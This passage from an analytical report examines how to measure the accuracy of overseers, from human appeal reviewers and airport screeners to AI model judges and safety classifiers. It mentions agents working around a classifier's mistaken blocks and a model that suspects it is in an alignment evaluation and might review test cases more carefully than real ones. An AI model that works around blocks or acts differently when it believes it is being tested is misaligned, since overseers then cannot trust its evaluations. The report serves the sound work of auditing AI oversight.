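The lower limit may also be slightly off. If the figures count appeals by the date Anthropic received or decided them, they include some appeals against bans from an earlier period and miss some against bans in June. This matters more when the number of bans is changing quickly. Anthropic could avoid the problem by following each month's bans until the appeals against them are finished.

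### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Users of a coding agent override it when they refuse a permission request. Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic figure quoted in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. The rise could mean that the agent now makes safer requests or that its users pay less attention.

A high approval rate fits both explanations because it depends on the agent as well as the person. In each row of the table, the person approves 9,700 of 10,000 requests:

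| | Dangerous requests | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Dangerous requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe agent, attentive person | 10 | 10 | 290 | 0 |
| Safe agent, inattentive person | 10 | 0 | 300 | 10 |
| Risky agent, inattentive person | 500 | 15 | 285 | 485 |

The attentive person refuses some harmless requests because they want the agent to do something else, while the inattentive person refuses about 3% of requests at random. The approval rate rules out only an attentive person with a very risky agent, because someone who refused all 500 dangerous requests could approve at most 95%.

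Anthropic thinks the 97% approval rate suggests that many users approve requests by reflex, and notes that the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans. Those rejections show that users are willing to disagree with the agent. But a user may reject a safe plan because it would build the wrong feature, so the gap between the two rates doesn't show how many dangerous commands users miss.

The 97% also leaves out commands that users have told the program to stop asking about. In June 2026, 48% of active users of the command-line version had approved in advance every shell command (a text instruction to the computer) or every program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same as approving every shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. If Anthropic counted these automatic approvals, the approval rate would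 be higher.

Exempting commands can instead raise the share of refusals in the published figure. A user who stops the program from asking about routine tests will see mostly less familiar requests, and may refuse a larger share of them. The same problem arises in the Medicare trial, where exempting reliable providers leaves a higher denial rate among the rest.

Anthropic's re-grading of flagged sessions from May and June 2026 provides some evidence about outcomes. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions in which users approved actions themselves and in 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

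This comparison is more informative than the approval rate, but it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose manual and auto mode each have 100,000 sessions, including 63 with serious harm, all of which the safety systems flag. If the systems also flag 937 harmless manual sessions and 2,562 harmless auto mode sessions, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm will be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the modes are equally safe. Grading a random sample of all sessions would avoid this problem, but the sample would have to be large because serious harm is rare.

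In auto mode, the closest equivalent to a reversal rate would be the share of the classifier's blocks that users override. Anthropic could calculate this from its logs, but the figure would exclude mistaken blocks that agents work around.

### Software that checks judges' drafts

AI also reviews human overseers. The Social Security Administration uses a program called Insight to check disability decisions for about 30 possible faults. As Glaze and colleagues explain, it extracts the findings and reasoning from the written decision and compares them with the agency's records. For example, if a decision cites a rule that applies only to people of a certain age, Insight checks the claimant's date of birth. It flags possible problems for the user but doesn't recommend an outcome.

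Staff at the Appeals Council have used Insight fully since late 2017 to examine decisions that judges have issued. Hearing offices have used it since late 2018 to check drafts before judges issue them. The agency's internal studies associate Insight with more corrections to drafts, better detection of faults on appeal and faster work. In an early trial, most staff who responded to a survey said its warnings were accurate and easy to interpret, but these staff had volunteered to use it.

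None of this shows whether Insight reduced remands. Glaze and colleagues report that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy and remand rates "have been limited". Fixing a fault in a draft also doesn't necessarily change who receives benefits.

The Appeals Council's remand rate would be a poor test of Insight because both the judges' staff and the reviewers use the software. Suppose 200 of 1,000 appealed decisions have a serious fault, and reviewers notice half of these and remand them. If hearing offices then use Insight to reduce the number of faulty decisions to 150, but reviewers using it notice 70% of them, remands rise from 100 to 105 even though the decisions have improved.

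Federal court remands would be a better measure because Insight is a tool for the agency's staff. The agency could also have introduced it first in randomly chosen hearing offices and compared their court remands with those of the other offices. Such a test seems worthwhile because years of quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals had no appreciable effect on remands.

### Setting these figures against the court evidence

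On all three measures in the table, Social Security denials in federal court fall between Medicare Advantage denials and Anthropic's account bans:

| Decisions | Share contested | Reversal rate | Reversals as a share of all such decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage denials, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Social Security denials in federal court, 2011–2015 | about 5–7% | 43% | 2–3% |
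| Traditional Medicare denials, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |
| Anthropic account bans, January–June 2026 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.4% |

The order of the rows does not show which system makes the most mistakes. A Social Security claimant who goes to court has already been through several stages of review, while a Medicare Advantage patient is usually asking for the first reconsideration. The standard of review and the effort required to appeal also differ. A doctor can contest an insurer's denial with a form and some records, but a disability claimant may have to find a lawyer.

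Several confounds are the same as in court. Obstacles to appeal may stop people with good claims, whether a hospital must operate without pay before it can appeal or an immigrant must first find a lawyer. New evidence can also make a reasonable decision look like a mistake, as when a missing medical record turns up or a Social Security claimant wins after a remand because they have become sicker. And Anthropic's reversal rate may have risen because of the reviewers, just as a judge's remand rate can change when the Board changes.

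New evidence is easier to account for when auditing AI software than when auditing a judge, because an auditor can use logs to repeat the software's first decision. If an insurer keeps each request exactly as its software first received it, along with that version of the software, it can run the request again with and without the documents added on appeal. If the software denies the original request but approves the complete one, the missing documents probably explain the reversal. If it denies both and the reviewer approves both, the software is probably at fault.

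Logs also make it easy to draw a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed, although someone still has to establish the right answers. Suppose Medicare Advantage insurers re-checked 1,000 unappealed denials and found that 20% were wrong. If reviewers were right about both the sample and the appeals, the overall share of wrong denials would be

9.3% + 88.5% × 20% = 27%

The 95% confidence interval would run from about 25% to 29%, compared with the range of 9% to 98% from appeals alone. The sample would still leave out patients whose doctors never sent a request.

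## Controlled tests of human and model overseers

A controlled test uses cases with established answers, so the auditor doesn't have to work out which decisions were right, as they would when re-checking a sample. The auditor can slip these cases into an overseer's ordinary work and count the mistakes. The result doesn't depend on who appeals or how strict the second reviewer is.

### False threats in real luggage

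Airport security officers search X-ray images of baggage for bombs, guns and knives, which almost never appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, a system that adds pre-recorded images of threats to the X-rays of some bags. When an officer finds one, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. It also records each officer's hit rate, the share of projected threats the officer finds. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. Under EU rules, officers at many airports whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

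Companies that pay people to label data use the same idea. They mix in items with an agreed label and drop workers who get too many of them wrong.

Known-answer cases matter most where bad cases are rare, because people miss a larger share of rare cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags with a threat fell from 50% to 1%. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when threats are rare, people look at fewer objects and want stronger evidence before they raise an alarm. They therefore find fewer threats and raise fewer false alarms.

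Known-answer test cases can reduce the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls on 250 screens, 10% of which contained a T. The students found more of the Ts in these 250 screens when the researchers added 50 known-answer screens with feedback. They also searched longer before deciding no T was there, an average of 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76. Scattering the extra screens through the task worked about as well as showing them together in the middle.

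A later experiment in the series suggests that the benefit came from making Ts seem more common, not from the feedback alone. When the students looked for both T and O, they improved mainly on the letter that appeared more often in the extra screens. An airport that projects mostly images of guns might therefore do little to help its officers find explosives.

Earlier attempts to improve detection had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, known-answer cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

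These results also affect how to interpret a test. Becker and colleagues' scattered screens raised the overall share of screens with a T from 10% to 25%. If half the actions in a test of human overseers are dangerous, the reviewers will probably be more alert than they are at work, where perhaps one action in a thousand is dangerous. A model that examines each action in a fresh session has no record of how many earlier actions were dangerous, so this problem should affect it less.

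### Scoring an overseer

An officer who flagged every bag would have a perfect hit rate, so the auditor also needs the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless bags the officer flags. Real threats are so rare that the share of ordinary bags the officer flags closely approximates this rate.

From the hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*, the auditor can calculate discrimination as *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), as before, and the threshold as

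*c* = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

A positive *c* means that the overseer is reluctant to flag cases, and a negative one means that the overseer flags them readily. Here are two invented officers:

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Projected threats found | 88% | 94% |
| Ordinary bags flagged | 3% | 15% |
| Discrimination (*d′*) | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Threshold (*c*) | 0.35 | −0.26 |

A minimum hit rate of 90% would send A for retraining and pass B, although A is better at telling threats from harmless objects. If A lowered the threshold enough to find 94% of threats, A would flag only about 7% of ordinary bags.

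### Do people catch an AI's mistakes?

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this way of scoring to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs, with a mistaken output corresponding to a bag with a threat. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that people have to notice the relevant clues before they can weigh them, and that a badly designed interface or too little time can prevent this. A low hit rate may therefore result from these conditions rather than from the person's ability.

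Scoring only the final decisions can hide poor oversight. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases. A reviewer who accepts every answer makes the right decision 90% of the time. Another reviewer, who catches five of the ten mistakes but wrongly overrules six correct answers, is right 89% of the time. The first reviewer scores higher despite not distinguishing correct answers from mistakes, while the second does so with a *d′* of about 1.5.

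An experiment can separate these effects by having people decide comparable cases with a correct AI answer, with a wrong one and with none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, who gave people pretrial case files with and without an algorithm's risk score. It also reports a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Adding a human reviewer, even an expert, therefore does not guarantee an independent check.

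The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of some AI systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) describes a choice between testing compliance with checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and with experiments, which take far more work. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer has a stop button, but measuring how often the reviewer presses it when necessary requires a test with planted mistakes.

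### Planted errors for model overseers

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on five models. In each of 19 tasks, an AI assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements, such as good food and a low price. The recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one requirement, and the overseer always saw a customer review that exposed any mistake. The researchers varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its work. Repeated runs produced 4,551 usable decisions.

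They expected that a detailed account might lull the overseers into approving mistakes, but it made them reject more correct work. These are the averages when the reviews did not name the restaurant they were about:

| | No account of the work | Detailed account with a claim to have verified the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Errors rejected | 99% | 100% |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 39% | 60% |
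| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| *d′* | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| *c* | −0.9 | −1.6 |

Accuracy fell by ten points because the overseers' threshold for rejecting recommendations had dropped. They were no worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. *z* is infinite at 100%, so the researchers adjusted extreme rates slightly, which makes the *d′* values rough.

The effect was strongest in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, whose false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. Labelling each review with its restaurant lowered the rate to 65%. The longer accounts had little effect on two Claude models. Qwen's stated confidence did not help identify its mistakes, since it averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when the model correctly accepted one.

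Half the recommendations in the test were wrong. Chen, Zheng and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, a detailed account is worth having only if a missed error is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 2% were wrong, the ratio would have to be about 735. The test used obvious evidence, so a detailed account might still hide a less obvious error.

### Asking the same model twice

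Running a model again on the same case measures its inconsistency directly, and doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Courts have to estimate a judge's inconsistency from grant rates or later hearings.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers. At a temperature of 1, a setting that makes a model's output fairly random, a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time, while different judges agreed 76% of the time. For yes-or-no decisions, these two kinds of disagreement have a simple relationship. If models 1 and 2 block a given action with probabilities *π₁* and *π₂* in any one run, then

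chance that the two models disagree = average chance that each disagrees with itself + (*π₁* − *π₂*)²

If both of the study's figures compare single runs, randomness accounts for 14 of the 24 points of disagreement between models, and lasting differences for the other 10. An auditor who ran each model once would have attributed all 24 points to lasting differences.

Rerunning the model more times on each case shows where the inconsistency comes from. If two runs differ on 14% of cases, the model could be equally likely to give either of two answers on 28% of cases and always give the same answer on the rest. It could also have about an 8% chance of giving an unusual answer on each case. Ten runs per case would distinguish these possibilities. In the first situation, the company should check whether its policy covers the cases where the answer varies. In the second, it could take a majority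 vote over several runs.

Some models are much more consistent than others. In the restaurant test, the two Claude models gave different decisions across three identical runs about 1% of the time, compared with 17% for MiniMax M2.5.

Changing an irrelevant detail is a harder test than repeating the case exactly. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 decisions in which 21 judge models compared two answers to the same question. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, the median judge changed its verdict in 9% of cases on a set of chatbot conversations and in 17% on a harder set with objectively correct answers. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict in 38% of cases on the harder set.

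Wording and format also affect model judges' verdicts. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compares models' safety verdicts on paraphrases and translations of the same text, which should receive the same verdict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges often gave one answer the higher score but preferred the other in a direct comparison.

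A model that never contradicts itself can still be wrong. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge that Norman and colleagues tested, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) finds that the judge with the more repeatable scores, of the two small judges it compares, agreed less with human ratings. Reruns can expose mistakes in cases with one right answer, but they can't prove that an overseer makes no mistakes.

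### Agreement with experts

Comparing a model's verdicts with experts' comes closer to measuring accuracy, but some agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts it:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The 96% agreement between the Claude Code classifier and a program that blocks at random, for example, corresponds to a *κ* of zero.

On the chatbot conversations, the best judge by this measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the experts 85% of the time and had a *κ* of 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference between these figures to chance agreement, which explains only part of it. If a judge would match the experts a third of the time by chance, as they assume, 85% agreement would give a *κ* of about 0.78. The 85% figure leaves out conversations that the experts called a tie, which may account for much of the rest.

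The ranking of judges also depends on the test. On questions with objectively correct answers, *κ* ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth place to near the bottom. A company should therefore test an overseer on the kind of case it will decide.

Experts don't always agree with each other. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners gave one Thai bar exam answer marks of 1, 7 and 8, and three model judges gave it between 5.5 and 6. The models look accurate when compared with the examiners' average of 5.3, but no examiner gave a mark close to theirs. An auditor should leave such cases out of the overseer's score and use them to find gaps in the marking rules.

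### Shared blind spots

When one model reviews another, both may make the same mistakes. Suppose the first model approves 10% of bad actions. A second model with the same error rate catches 90% of the bad actions the first approved if the two models' mistakes are independent. If it shares 80% of the first model's blind spots, it catches at most 20% of them. The reversal rate is then lower, even though the first model is no more accurate.

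Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the models' false approval rates are *a₁* and *a₂*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes, the share of bad actions that both approve is

*a₁a₂* + *ρ* × √(*a₁*(1 − *a₁*) × *a₂*(1 − *a₂*))

The table applies this to 1,000 bad actions and 9,000 harmless ones. The first model approves 100 of the bad actions and all the harmless ones. The second model reviews every approval and never objects to a harmless action.

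| Correlation between mistakes | Bad approvals caught | Bad approvals left | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 90 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 0.25 | 68 | 32 | 0.7% |
| 0.39 | 55 | 45 | 0.6% |
| 0.78 (80% shared) | 20 | 80 | 0.2% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.25 between models' answers to true-or-false questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 between models' judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. Correlations vary with the task, but at these levels a second model would still catch most of the first one's mistakes, though it would miss three to five times as many as an independent reviewer would.

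Reviewers also favour models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. They measured similarity by how often two models gave the same answers, after subtracting the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

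The likely mechanism is that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a four-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. As a result, judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

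Goel et al. and Kim et al. both found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Better models make fewer mistakes, so a second reviewer may still leave fewer bad approvals in total. But it could catch a smaller share of the mistakes that remain.

Adding more reviewers helps less than their number suggests. If *k* judges' mistakes have an average correlation of *ρ*, Kohli estimates the number of independent votes they are worth as

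*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong. Some of those errors may be cases with no clear right answer, because Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct even when people were divided.

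*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, similarly estimates that 21 judges were worth 2.6 votes. That panel still beat each of its members, whereas the best judge on Kohli's panel did about as well as Kohli's whole panel or better.

Evidence is mixed on whether using models from different companies reduces shared mistakes. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests of 15 openly available models, mistakes were less correlated when the two models in a pair came from different families. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 for same-family pairs and 0.26 for different-family pairs, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's error rate mattered at least as much as whether the two came from the same family.

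Newer models may share fewer mistakes on complicated work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as checkers of research and coding tasks. Their mistakes overlapped by 16% and 21%. If those figures are the percentage of two models' combined mistakes that both made, then for two equally accurate models, about 28% to 34% of each model's mistakes would also be made by the other. These figures may not hold for a company's own overseers, but the company can measure their overlap on cases with known answers.

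### Finding shared mistakes without an answer key

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that can sometimes prove two models have made the same mistake, even when no one knows the right answer. The auditor asks both models about two statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both statements, they have both accepted the false one.

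Suppose two models answer 100 such pairs. They both accept the false statement in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The check proves that both models accepted at least 6% of the false statements, but it misses the other 4%, where at least one model gave consistent but wrong answers. For an agent's actions, the two statements could be "the user authorised this command" and "the user did not authorise this command".

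On three of the researchers' datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the check could prove an error rate of only 2% to 11%. The check works worst on models trained to answer such pairs consistently, because they can be wrong without contradicting themselves. A result of zero is therefore not evidence that two models share no mistakes.

### When the overseer notices the test

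Known-answer cases measure ordinary performance only if they look like ordinary cases. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 airport officers to rate 600 images with projected threats. The officers judged 34% unrealistic because the threat seemed to pass through another object, lay at an odd angle, or was somewhere no attacker would put it (for example, a gun on top of a small purse). The share was 65% when the system projected the threat onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it projected the threat onto a bag.

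An officer who learned to recognise the fake images could score well without becoming better at finding real weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, compared with 12% for projected threats at the airport studied by Riz à Porta and colleagues. The places and methods differ, but a high score on projected images does not guarantee that an officer will find real weapons.

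Models can also suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An overseer with the same suspicion might review test cases more carefully than real ones, which would make its hit rate higher in the test than in real use.

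The 96% figure doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real work, because it might suspect a test just as often in real cases. If so, the suspicion need not bias the score. The auditor should therefore compare how often an overseer mentions being tested in known-answer cases and in ordinary ones, although a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

A second check is to ask another model to tell test cases from ordinary ones. If it does better than chance, the overseer might also be able to recognize the tests. Replaying real cases whose outcome has since become clear makes the tests more realistic, but it leaves out mistakes that nobody has discovered.

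### Combining expert labels with model judgments

Experts can instead label a random sample of real decisions, which avoids artificial cases but is expensive. Model judgments are cheap but biased. An auditor can combine the two, using the expert labels to estimate the error rate and the model judgments to correct for chance variation in the sample.

Suppose an overseer has approved 100,000 actions. Experts check 500 at random, and a reviewing model checks all 100,000. In the sample, their verdicts are:

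| | Experts say wrong | Experts say right |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the approval | 25 | 15 |
| Model passes the approval | 5 | 455 |

The experts find that 6% of the sample was wrong. The model flags 8% of the sample but only 7% of all approvals, so the sample probably contains more bad approvals than usual. The combined estimate is

expert rate + *λ* × (model's rate for all approvals − model's rate in the sample)

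Here *λ* is the rate at which experts find mistakes in approvals the model flagged, minus the rate in approvals it did not flag, or 25/40 − 5/460 = 0.61. The estimate is 6% + 0.61 × (7% − 8%) = 5.4%. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.9% to 6.9%, compared with 3.9% to 8.1% using the expert labels alone. Adding the model's judgments narrows the interval almost as much as doubling the number of expert labels would. This kind of method is called prediction-powered inference.

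The model's blind spots make it less useful but do not bias the estimate, because the experts' labels determine the estimate's overall level. If the model's flags were unrelated to the experts' verdicts, *λ* would be about zero and the estimate would use only the experts' labels. The method does depend on the experts being right and on the sample being random.

Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. In that case, an auditor who would need 1,000 labels without the judge would still need at least 500 with it, however many judgments it makes.

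Experts can sometimes save time by checking only part of each case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divided the review of about 3,400 scientific papers into ten aspects, such as novelty and soundness. A model rated every aspect, and a statistical rule chose which human ratings to add. With 20% to 30% of the human ratings, the system predicted the papers' final review scores about as well as it did with all of them. Those scores are human opinions, so the result shows that the method can reproduce reviewers' judgments, including any mistakes, with less work.
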